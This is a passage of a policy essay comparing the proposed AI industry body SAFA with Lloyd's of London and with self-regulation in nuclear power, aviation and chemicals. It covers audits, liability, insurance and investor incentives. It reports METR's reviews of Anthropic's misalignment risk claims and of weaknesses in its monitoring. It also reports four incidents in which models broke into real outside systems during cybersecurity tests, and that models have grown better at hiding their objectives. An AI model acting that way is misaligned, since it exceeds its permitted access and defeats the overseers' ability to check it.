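Managing agents at Lloyd's hired auditors from an approved list. In 1982 several of those auditors warned that asbestos liabilities were impossible to determine, but some went on signing accounts without qualification. Nguyen and colleagues compare AI companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their products before the 2008 financial crisis. An auditor or rating agency that was strict might lose the client.

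METR's work on Anthropic is the best available evidence of what an outside reviewer can do in AI. In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report arguing, among other things, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. In October, METR assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

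Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The terms of the review limited what it could establish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage, but it removed nothing. METR says it changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the draft.

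With this access, METR could judge whether Anthropic's conclusion followed from the evidence it presented. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But METR could not check the internal report against the company's records, so if Anthropic had overlooked something, METR would probably have overlooked it too.

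That possibility is realistic. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases where its models had broken into real outside systems, and found three. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed some that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Preparing for an outside reviewer exposed the gap before METR had read the transcripts, which is a good argument for having outside reviewers even if they have little power.

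METR got much more access for two assessments it published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, this time the risk from AI that automates research. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The greater access made the results harder for others to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and give its main conclusions. Anthropic's reason is plausible, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see. A public regulator could read the full version and keep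 it confidential.

Critics question whether METR is independent enough to be trusted in this way. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a building with some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to decline to audit that client.

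Amodei has promised outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The access could be very useful, but the comparison is too generous. A bank supervisor's authority comes from the law, and the bank cannot end the arrangement over findings it dislikes.

Still, METR has behaved better than many of the auditors at Lloyd's. It published its doubts in October, and it had earlier said that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). Social ties do not seem to have kept METR quiet either time, though they might affect less visible choices, such as what it asks to see.

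A lack of good methods may be a harder problem than a lack of independence. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people are discussing auditing before the science is ready for it. Companies do not make standard safety claims that an auditor could prove or disprove, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Asbestos losses were also extremely hard to estimate, but the actuaries working on Equitas eventually produced a figure from old policies and a long record of claims. AI auditors have no comparable record of catastrophes.

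For now, auditors may do better to check a lab's procedures than to certify that a model is safe. Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying processes and continuous monitoring, because a test result can go out of date when a model changes. SAFA could also assign auditors to labs and pay the auditors from a common fund, so that no lab could pick a lenient one, but nothing published so far suggests that it plans to.

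### Can the body punish a large member?

Before 1983 Lloyd's could expel a member only through a procedure too cumbersome to be of much use against Sasse. The Forum has no penalties, and none of the reports about SAFA describes any.

Thomas argues that voluntary rules are likely to fail because labs that follow them lose ground to competitors. He cites Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new models, saying it made little sense to bind itself alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead". He also says OpenAI cut the time it spent testing before release. If a careful lab takes two extra months to test a model, its rivals can use that time to win its customers. A mandatory rule removes most of that disadvantage, though foreign labs could still gain if it did not cover them.

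He therefore wants Congress to create an AI equivalent of the SEC and require every company above certain levels of computing power, revenue and research spending to join an industry body. The Frontier Model Forum could become that body. By his account every major frontier lab except xAI already belongs to it, and it mainly lacks statutory powers, compulsory membership and government oversight. The new agency would approve its rules and have the final say on penalties. (American constitutional law limits how far Congress can hand public power to a private organisation.)

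In Thomas's example, a model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk. The lab would then have to run further safety tests and submit the results before release. If the results were inadequate, it would have to fix the model or keep it off the market. If it released the model anyway, the Forum could suspend it and impose a fine backed by federal law, and the agency might be able to sue if the Forum did nothing.

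This answers the question much better than SAFA has so far. But legal power helps only if somebody is willing to use it. The Council of Lloyd's could have demanded exposure figures from spiral syndicates in the 1980s but did not, and FINRA was slow to use its "restricted" label. Thomas acknowledges that a body with only a dozen very influential members would need a supervising agency ready to intervene. He also thinks so few companies would be easier to watch than thousands of brokers, which seems right.

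A voluntary AI body would also have less leverage over its members than Lloyd's did, because Google needs nothing from SAFA to sell AI. Hassabis told Axios that being a recognised frontier lab would carry prestige, but prestige is unlikely to outweigh a delay that costs a company hundreds of millions of dollars. SAFA's approval would matter more if governments or large customers refused to buy models without it.

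In June 2026 the US government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure, according to Axios. The labs therefore have something to gain from a predictable regulator, even a strict one. An industry body could write clearer rules in advance, but it would still need government backing to enforce them against a company that refused to comply.

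### Can people harmed by its mistakes sue it?

Section 14 and later court rulings prevented Names from getting damages from Lloyd's for careless regulation. FINRA is no better a model here, because American courts have generally protected such bodies from damages claims over their regulatory work. Neither Hassabis's essay nor the reports about SAFA discuss liability.

If an auditor certified by SAFA approved a lab's controls and the lab's model then shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the lab. If it also sued SAFA for certifying an incompetent auditor, it would probably have to show that SAFA owed it a duty of care. Names failed to show that Lloyd's owed them one, even though they were its members and had paid for its regulation. An American court might decide differently, but the hospital's relationship with SAFA would be more distant than the Names' relationship with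 Lloyd's.

The hospital would also have a stronger moral claim than the Names did, because its patients would not have agreed to take on the risk. The Names had chosen to join Lloyd's and signed up to unlimited liability, even if many did not understand it.

It is reasonable to give an AI body some protection from lawsuits, since a lab that it wrongly blocked might sue for enormous losses, and fear of that could make its staff timid. Section 14 protected Lloyd's from suits by its members but left policyholders free to sue. That was hard on Names because they were both members and victims. SAFA's members would be the labs, so a similar clause could protect it from the companies it regulates while leaving hospitals and other outsiders free to sue.

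### Are the leading labs forming a cartel?

Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, agrees that AI needs guardrails, but in a blog post quoted by The Straits Times he disputes who should write the rules, who should have a say in them and whom they protect. He fears that SAFA's rules would hurt the founders' competitors, whereas the insiders' rules at Lloyd's mainly hurt the Names, who supplied the capital.

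A cartel is usually a group of competitors who agree to raise prices or limit what they sell. There is no public evidence that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to either. But an agreement to delay new models would limit supply for a time, even if its only purpose was safety. On 12 September, Amodei called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Hassabis supported him. Companies like Cohere could catch up if only the leading labs slowed down, but the leaders could keep their lead if a common rule slowed everyone equally.

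The cost of compliance could also favour the founders. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, which startups and open-source developers would find much harder. Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing, so the cost of following safety rules would hardly keep anyone out.

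He is probably right about a company that trains a frontier model from scratch. If certification cost $5 million, it would add 0.25% to the cost of a $2 billion project. But a small company that spent $20 million adapting somebody else's open model would pay 25% more. Its model might be just as dangerous, so exempting it could defeat the purpose of certification. SAFA could reduce the problem by charging small developers less.

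Cohere is a competitor with an obvious interest in weaker rules for itself, and it is premature to call SAFA a cartel before it has published any standards. But Gomez's questions are fair, because three companies are designing the body and have not yet decided who may join. The companies would be more convincing if they gave smaller developers a vote before setting the thresholds.

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that fear of an antitrust investigation may also deter the labs from testing models together or sharing safety information, even where the benefits are clear. He looks for ways to adapt US antitrust policy to allow such work while keeping the policy's main principles. Thomas thinks a statute would solve much of the problem, because brokerage firms can agree on common standards through FINRA under a system that Congress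 created. Without a statute, SAFA would have less power than FINRA and more legal risk.

Government supervision would not remove the danger of collusion. In 1994 economists found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, which FINRA's predecessor regulated, were avoiding prices that ended in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more on many shares, so an investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares could lose $250 to the dealers instead of $125. The SEC supervised the regulator but had not prevented this. Thomas notes that the SEC afterwards required more varied boards with seats for the public. SAFA, as reported, would have no supervisor that could require such changes.

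## Who supplies the money for frontier AI and who bears the losses

At Lloyd's, the Names supplied the capital and bore most of the losses. In AI, those who supply the money and those who bear the losses are largely different people. Investors can lose everything they put in, but any damage that a lab cannot pay for falls on the people who suffered it or on taxpayers.

### Where the money comes from

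The largest technology companies pay for much of their AI work with profits from their older businesses, and some now want outside money too. Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). These companies also invest in other labs. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, by Augment's count in *Anthropic's S-1*, and Microsoft has backed OpenAI since 2019.

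Venture capital firms and government investment funds supplied much of the labs' early money. When Anthropic announced a $13 billion funding round in September 2025, it listed Singapore's GIC, the Qatar Investment Authority and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan among the investors.

The public can now invest as well. In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering ever (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The previous record was the $75 billion raised in June by SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's lab, xAI. The offering price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion (ABC15, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026), so the new shareholders own a little over 5% of it. Up to 20% of the offering, or about $16 billion, was for individual investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026).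 In June, OpenAI, valued at $852 billion, filed confidentially for its own offering (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*).

Many pension savers own part of an AI lab without having chosen to. An index fund buys every company on a list, such as 500 of the largest in America, so its savers own shares in Google's parent company, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta.

Lenders pay for many of the chips and data centres. Augment mentions a reported chip lease of about $36 billion that several lenders were going to share and that would not appear as debt in Anthropic's accounts. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic has made $750 billion of computing commitments. Some of these contracts require minimum payments even if demand falls. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand before the share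 offering, so its commitments were almost six times its cash.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the American public must publish a prospectus that explains what could go wrong. Anthropic's has 69,800 words on risk, which would take most people nearly five hours to read. Meta's had 15,600.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warns its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The prospectus also warns that Anthropic's models do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that research. Models have also become better at hiding their objectives, which may make their alignment harder to measure. The prospectus discloses the four break-ins by Anthropic's models during cybersecurity tests.

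A Name who joined Lloyd's in 1982 received a brochure describing rigorous audits and was often not warned about asbestos. Anthropic's shareholders have been warned of the risk of catastrophe, but the prospectus can't include its likelihood because nobody knows it.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's IPO prospectus still plays down the danger, mentioning extinction only briefly and treating alignment mostly as a mundane problem. Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, keeps a register of 103 AI risks, compiled with Oxfam, that records who bore the costs. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026), he points out that the prospectus covers harm to other people only as something that might cost Anthropic money. It does not mention deskilling, for example, in which people who rely on AI lose the ability to do the work themselves.

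Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance shareholders' interests with the public's. Chakravorti therefore wants it to publish, alongside the prospectus, a second document about the risks to everyone else. This seems reasonable, since a prospectus exists to protect people who buy shares.

### Shareholders compared with Names

| | External Name in 1988 | Shareholder in Anthropic | Pension saver in an index fund | Lender |
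|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most they can lose | Everything they own | What they paid for the shares | Their savings in the fund | The loan and unpaid interest |
| What they know | Old results and what their agent tells them | A long prospectus and regular accounts | Usually very little | The company's finances and the loan terms |
| How they can leave | Resign, but stay liable for open years | Sell the shares | Switch funds, if the pension plan allows it | Sell the loan or wait for repayment |
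| Voice in the rules | A vote for 8 of the 28 Council seats | A vote, but the founders have control | None directly | Conditions in the loan contract |

Someone who bought 100 Anthropic shares in the offering paid $8,300 and can lose no more than that, while there was no limit to what a Name at Lloyd's could lose.

Shareholders can also leave much more easily than Names could, and like the Names who left before the asbestos claims arrived, they can keep their profits while others pay. If a lab cuts its testing in 2027 and the damage appears in 2029, a shareholder who sold in 2028 keeps the profit from the faster release.

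Anthropic's shareholders arguably have less say than the Names did. Mowshowitz explains that the founders will largely control the company through a special class of shares. Together with the employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and are eventually supposed to elect most of its board. The published plans for SAFA, the labs' proposed standards body, don't give the labs' shareholders a vote on its rules either.

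### When a company cannot pay for the damage

The most important difference between Lloyd's and AI labs is that a lab's shareholders have limited liability, so they do not have to pay its debts. Lloyd's policyholders mostly got their money, in large part because the Names had unlimited liability.

Suppose that a lab has assets worth $100 billion and no debts. Its model shuts down power stations across a continent, and courts order the lab to pay for $300 billion of damage. The shareholders lose their $100 billion. The victims get at most $100 billion, and they or the government must absorb the other $200 billion. If the owners had been Names, they would have owed that $200 billion themselves. (For a million equal shareholders that would be $200,000 each, so unlimited liability would hardly work for ordinary savers.)

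Borrowing would leave the victims with even less. If the lab also owed $50 billion for chips, and those lenders ranked equally with the victims, then $100 billion would be split across $350 billion of claims. The victims would get about $86 billion.

Limited liability can also lead a lab to spend too little on prevention. Suppose the debt-free lab has a 1% chance of causing this disaster next year, and could halve that chance by spending $1 billion on safety. The spending would prevent an expected $1.5 billion of damage (0.5% of $300 billion), which is more than it costs. But it would save the shareholders an expected $500 million (0.5% of $100 billion), so they would do better to refuse. Owners with unlimited liability, and enough money to pay for the damage, would approve it.

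Anthropic now has enough cash to pay for a very large accident, and Google is even richer. Smaller labs would run out of money much sooner. But Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation is a poor guide to what victims could collect, because a disaster that led governments to ban its models would destroy much of that value.

When losses exceed what a lab can pay, the public's position is the closest to that of the Names. The public bears the excess with no cap, but it never agreed to do so and collects no premiums.

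### Trout's case for compulsory insurance

Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" if it has too little money to pay for the harm it might cause. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a remedy based on the rules for nuclear power. The developer of a frontier model would be solely liable for a catastrophe, even if nobody could prove that it had been careless. Its liability would be capped well above what it could afford, and it would have to buy insurance.

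The insurance has to be compulsory because a firm gains little by insuring against damages it would never have to pay. Once it must buy cover, it pays for some of the risk in advance each year. Trout also expects insurance to correct for overconfidence, since the companies that push ahead fastest may be those that most underestimate the danger.

In the example, $20 billion of insurance against a 1% risk would cost about $200 million a year, ignoring the insurer's expenses and profit. Halving the risk would save the lab $100 million in premiums. That saving plus the shareholders' $500 million is still less than the $1 billion cost of the precaution, so cheaper premiums alone would not be enough. But the insurer could refuse to cover the lab until it took the precaution. If the law required labs to have cover to operate, the lab would have to comply unless it could find a more lenient insurer.

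In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) no longer treats inability to pay as the industry's main problem. He puts more weight on the race for customers, founders' overconfidence, and competitors' ability to copy safety research without paying for it. He estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of insurance in total, an amount the largest technology companies could pay themselves. He also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash.

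Insurance can make these problems better or worse. A company that has cover may take less care because somebody else will pay. Insurers reduce harm only if their inspections, conditions and research more than make up for this. Trout finds that this is more likely when:

- the danger is a rare catastrophe that hurts outsiders, because customers already punish companies for products that often hurt them;
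- the insurer has a lot at stake in one policy (people in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million get far more attention);
- the insurer specialises in one industry, or its customers own it;
- there is little competition, so a customer cannot leave for an insurer with weaker demands.

He therefore recommends requiring a few large developers to insure against catastrophes with one specialist insurer, preferably owned by the labs. The labs could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries.

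Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though he says it did not fund the research. His conditions fit what happened at Lloyd's. The reinsurers in the LMX spiral competed hard and checked little, so their presence did not make anyone more careful. An insurer with no rivals could not be undercut on price, but it could still misjudge the risk. Trout finds that insurers price recognised dangers fairly well, even nuclear accidents, but do badly with those they have not imagined, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some AI catastrophes could easily be dangers that insurers have not imagined.

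### How insurers treat AI risk now

Many insurers are preparing to stop covering AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from a Washington think tank, cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from business policies. More than 60 insurers filed such exclusions for their upcoming policies. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording rules out claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A restaurant could lose its cover because a customer alleged that a chatbot had written the wrong allergy advice, even if a waiter wrote it. (Some insurers may never use these exclusions. AIG says it has no current plans to.)

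The labs have little insurance compared with the claims against them. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in insurance for new AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a single copyright case. Both have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive can help a company plan for losses, but unless the captive buys reinsurance, the money for victims still comes from the same corporate group.

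The labs also pass risk to customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the previous 12 months' fees, except for intellectual property claims. A clinic that paid $50,000 in fees and lost $5 million because of a bad diagnosis might recover only $50,000 from OpenAI. The clinic's own insurer might also refuse to pay if its policy excludes losses involving AI.

Insurers' caution makes sense, because thousands of companies use the same few models. An insurer can normally expect a bad year for one customer to be an ordinary year for most others. If a faulty update to one model causes losses at 10,000 customers on the same day, insuring all of them spreads very little risk. Gooda Walker's Names had the same problem with hurricanes. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

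Some insurers are offering new cover. In 2025 the start-up Testudo was developing AI insurance with help from Lloyd's and planned to launch by the end of that year (Insurance Times, 2025). It uses data on lawsuits and can quote a price the same day without connecting to the customer's systems, but an insurer that doesn't look inside a company will struggle to reward good safety practices. Beazley, which manages syndicates at Lloyd's, now requires customers to answer questions about how they govern AI. That is closer to the role Trout has in mind, but these specialist products are limited to $25 million to $50 million per customer, according to CSIS.

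Underwriters at Lloyd's do not seem very worried yet. In a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents managing agents, only 18% of the 144 responses described customers' management of AI risks as inadequate. But the association says most answers rested on opinion, because underwriters had little data on claims or on how customers used AI. The survey also concentrated on ordinary business losses, such as those from bad professional advice, so its results are weak evidence about catastrophes. After asbestos and the LMX spiral, Lloyd's has good reason to distrust underwriters' confidence about losses they have not measured.

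CSIS wants Congress to prepare a scheme for the government to cover AI catastrophes too large for private insurers. Victims would be more likely to be compensated, but taxpayers would take on losses that shareholders can already avoid. The government could reduce this unfairness by charging labs premiums based on their risk, as Trout suggests.

### Would investors make the labs safer?

Investors have good reasons to want a lab to prevent everyday harm. If a model deletes customers' files, the customers will leave and the shares will probably fall. Investors have less reason to want the lab to prevent a rare disaster that hurts strangers, because a lab may go for years without one and gets few new customers by preventing it.

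Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Its computing contracts add to the pressure not to delay new models. If the $750 billion were due evenly over ten years, a two-month delay would not increase its computing bill, but Anthropic would still owe $12.5 billion for those months while waiting for the new model's revenue. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow down alone. The founders' control could help them resist investors who want less spending on safety, but also those who want more.

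Investors with money in many companies have a stronger interest in preventing catastrophes. Suppose an index fund owns 5% of the lab in the example and 5% of all the companies that the power cuts would damage. Its share of the precaution's $1 billion cost is $50 million, and the precaution saves it an expected $75 million (5% of $1.5 billion). The fund should therefore favour a precaution that the lab's other shareholders would reject. But if half of the damage the lab could not pay for fell on households, the fund would only break even. It would also gain nothing financially from preventing deaths that did not affect its investments.

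Extinction would be even harder for investors to price. Before the filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how lawyers would word a warning about it. An investor who sold Anthropic shares to buy shares in a supermarket would gain no protection, because those would be worthless too. A high share price is therefore very weak evidence that investors think extinction is unlikely.

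Investor pressure will probably reduce harm that drives away the labs' customers, but do much less to prevent catastrophes. Large index funds could push labs to do more, for instance by asking them to carry catastrophe insurance and publish the insurer's conditions. At Anthropic, however, the funds would have to persuade the founders.

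## What brings in outside oversight, and when

If investors will not push the labs to prevent catastrophes, governments may have to. At Lloyd's, government intervention took a very long time, though the length of the delay depends on which warning counts as the first.

| Warning or decision | Date | Time until the FSA took over in November 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher finds the committee's powers inadequate | May 1980 | 21 years 6 months |
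| Neill finds Names less protected than other investors | January 1987 | 14 years 10 months |
| Lloyd's announces its first overall loss for 21 years | June 1991 | 10 years 5 months |
| A Commons committee calls for an outside regulator | May 1995 | 6 years 6 months |
| The government announces FSA supervision | January 1998 | 3 years 10 months |

June 1991 is a little fairer to count from than 1980, because by then anyone could see that something had gone badly wrong. In 1980 Fisher wanted a stronger self-regulator, and Parliament created one about two years later. But Lloyd's reported its results about three years late, so even a government that acted within weeks of June 1991 would have prevented few of the losses of 1988 to 1992.

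### What moved the politicians

The size of the losses clearly mattered. Parliament still trusted self-regulation after the PCW fraud cost Names tens of millions of pounds, but losses of £8 billion ended that trust. Size does not explain the timing, however, because Lloyd's had announced the last of the five losses by 1995 and settled with most Names in 1996, while the government acted only in 1998.

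Many of the victims were unusually well placed to complain. In a Commons motion, *Inquiry into Lloyd's Insurance Market*, Hain (1992) counted some 60 MPs who were Names, including ministers. The Independent's *Tory losses at Lloyd's revealed* put the likely losses of leading Conservatives at between about £100,000 and £1.5 million each. The newspaper also reported that Paul Marland, a Conservative MP, had lost £480,000. His bankruptcy would have forced a by-election, and the government's majority was down to 15, which the loss of eight seats to other parties would have wiped out. UK Parliament's *Honourable Members And The Lloyds Insurance Market (No.2)*, a motion that 49 MPs signed, counted 23 government MPs on badly hit syndicates and demanded independent regulation.

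Harm to powerful people was not enough to produce a regulator quickly. Ministers refused a public inquiry in 1992, and the Conservatives left office in 1997 without having legislated. One reason may be that an MP facing bankruptcy needed money, which a new regulator could not give him. Marland applied to the Lloyd's hardship committee for a settlement. Hain wanted an inquiry into moves to bail out MPs, following talks between the trade department and the Council of Lloyd's. A writer in The Independent thought the talk of by-elections was a crude attempt to pressure the government, and noticed that it had revived just after Lloyd's offered its members less help than they expected. The MPs' losses drew a great deal of political attention to Lloyd's, but much of it focused on compensation.

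Lawsuits probably did more to change opinion. In October 1994 the Gooda Walker judgment established that underwriters had been negligent. Seven months later, The Independent reported, the Commons committee concluded that trust in Lloyd's would not return without an outside body to police it. The lawsuits also threatened to leave Lloyd's without the cash to pay claims. But if they had been the main reason for outside regulation, the pressure for it should have eased after the 1996 settlement ended most of them.

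American regulators got results fastest. New York's insurance department found that Lloyd's American fund was too small, and Lloyd's put more money in trust. Lloyd's could hardly refuse, because it needed the American business. But the department wanted security for policyholders, and there is little sign that it cared who supervised Lloyd's in London.

New investors had a good opportunity to insist on a regulator in 1993, when Lloyd's badly needed their money. But companies began joining in January 1994, almost eight years before the FSA took over regulation, apparently because limited liability was enough for them.

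Lloyd's also stopped resisting, which seems to have helped decide when outside oversight arrived, although Pearson describes a fierce rearguard action by traditionalists. In 1995 its chief executive, Peter Middleton, said he would love to run the market and leave somebody else responsible for making sure it was done properly, according to The Independent. Business Insurance reported that a panel Lloyd's set up the following year proposed wider powers for the trade department, and that the Council accepted the panel's main recommendations.

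The new Labour government was also already reorganising financial regulation. The minister Helen Liddell told the Commons that FSA supervision of Lloyd's was part of those wider reforms, and she declined to hold the separate review that the Treasury Committee had recommended (Hansard). Ministers could easily add Lloyd's to a law they were already writing. Without that law, Lloyd's might have been left with only the milder oversight its own panel had suggested.

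The losses made outside regulation possible, the lawsuits helped to show who was at fault, and political convenience largely determined the year it began. One case cannot show whether this pattern is typical, but three American industries offer a rough test.

### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission called for strict public standards and also told the industry to police its own standards of excellence. Nine months after the accident, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The national commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico later studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies.

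When the commission examined INPO, the institute was inspecting each of 66 nuclear sites every two years. An inspection took five or six weeks, including two at the plant. About a third of the 20 or so inspectors were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other utilities just for that inspection. INPO paid salaries comparable to the industry's, so it could hire people who understood the plants.

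Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 utilities' chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. Usually between 7 and 10 of the 66 sites got a 3 or a 4. A chief executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant shutting the plant, though no site had received one since the late 1980s. Jim von Suskil, an executive at the power company NRG Energy, told Claims Journal (2010) that the chief executives were "really challenged by their peers" about how they would improve.

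Money was also at stake. The utilities insured their plants through a mutual company, which charged lower premiums for sites with top grades. It also required members to belong to INPO or show how they would get equivalent oversight. No utility had ever left INPO, and the commission thought the insurer's board would quickly discuss cancelling the cover of any that did.

Above all, INPO had a public regulator behind it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) remained legally responsible for checking that every plant obeyed federal safety rules. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters and held more inspections and meetings, but the owner's response did not satisfy it. The NRC eventually ordered a shutdown. An industry panel then condemned the owner's plan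 for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO found the problems and its criticism helped to remove the executives, but the process took more than three years and needed the NRC to close the plant.

Automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the following decades, and the oil spill commission thought INPO deserved part of the credit. That seems fair, although the NRC was inspecting the same plants, so nobody can cleanly separate the two effects. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether a body the industry pays for can be impartial. The public cannot judge for itself because INPO shows its grades only to the industry and its insurer.

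Some of this would transfer badly to AI. Nuclear utilities used a small number of known designs and competed little with one another, so an inspector from one could inspect another's plant without learning much of commercial value. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting how Anthropic trains its models could learn a great deal. SAFA would probably need more permanent inspectors than INPO had, or strict rules about where its inspectors could work next.

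The commission also warned about self-policing without a strong regulator behind it. From 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities had a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash, and the federal environmental agency stepped back from regulating it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water.

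### Airlines

Two American airliners crashed within ten weeks in 1996, killing 340 people. According to the timeline of ASIAS, a government and industry programme that pools airlines' safety data, a White House commission responded in February 1997. It told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to cut the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. That autumn the FAA and the industry set up a joint safety team.

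The team looks for dangers before they cause a crash, and airlines adopt its remedies voluntarily. For example, pilots reported false alarms from the device that warns them when they are too close to the ground, and some were learning to ignore it. Analysts used the pooled data to find what caused the false alarms, and the team developed two remedies that reduced them. A single airline might not have had enough cases to find the pattern.

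The FAA lets people report honest mistakes without punishment, but it still takes legal action over reckless or flagrant violations and can stop an airline from flying. The risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018). The agency credits this approach along with new aircraft and regulations, but it is assessing its own programme.

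Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. They conclude that voluntary initiatives can serve an important function in AI by using the labs' expertise and resources. They address their recommendations to national regulators and to industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum.

The examples of INPO and the airline safety team support that conclusion. But Simpson and colleagues chose two industries in which joint bodies had been key to improving safety, so their study cannot show how often such bodies fail. The chemical industry is a useful check.

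### Chemicals

In December 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Almost five years later, in October 1989, the main American chemical trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

The codes required certain activities but set no targets for results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for instance, but in theory it could comply by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed itself once a year, and by the late 1990s the association had not expelled any for falling short.

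King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of business.

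The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than similar companies that did not. After 1990, members improved no faster than non-members. By some calculations they improved more slowly, though this difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look worse.

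Toxic emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. Anyone who looked only at the members would have seen a large improvement and might have credited Responsible Care. Similarly, when AI labs that have signed a voluntary agreement report progress, the agreement may not be the cause, because models from labs outside it may be improving just as fast.

The oil spill commission viewed Responsible Care more favourably and cited research that attributed the programme's success to peer pressure. I would trust the emissions data more for the early years, but the programme later changed.

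 After the study, the association brought in outside checks and a way of disciplining members who fell short. King, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, sees signs that these changes helped. (He is judging reforms that his own research prompted.)

### Was Lloyd's unusually slow?

| | Trigger | Response | Delay | Public regulator beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
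| Nuclear power | Three Mile Island, March 1979 | INPO, December 1979 | 9 months | Yes |
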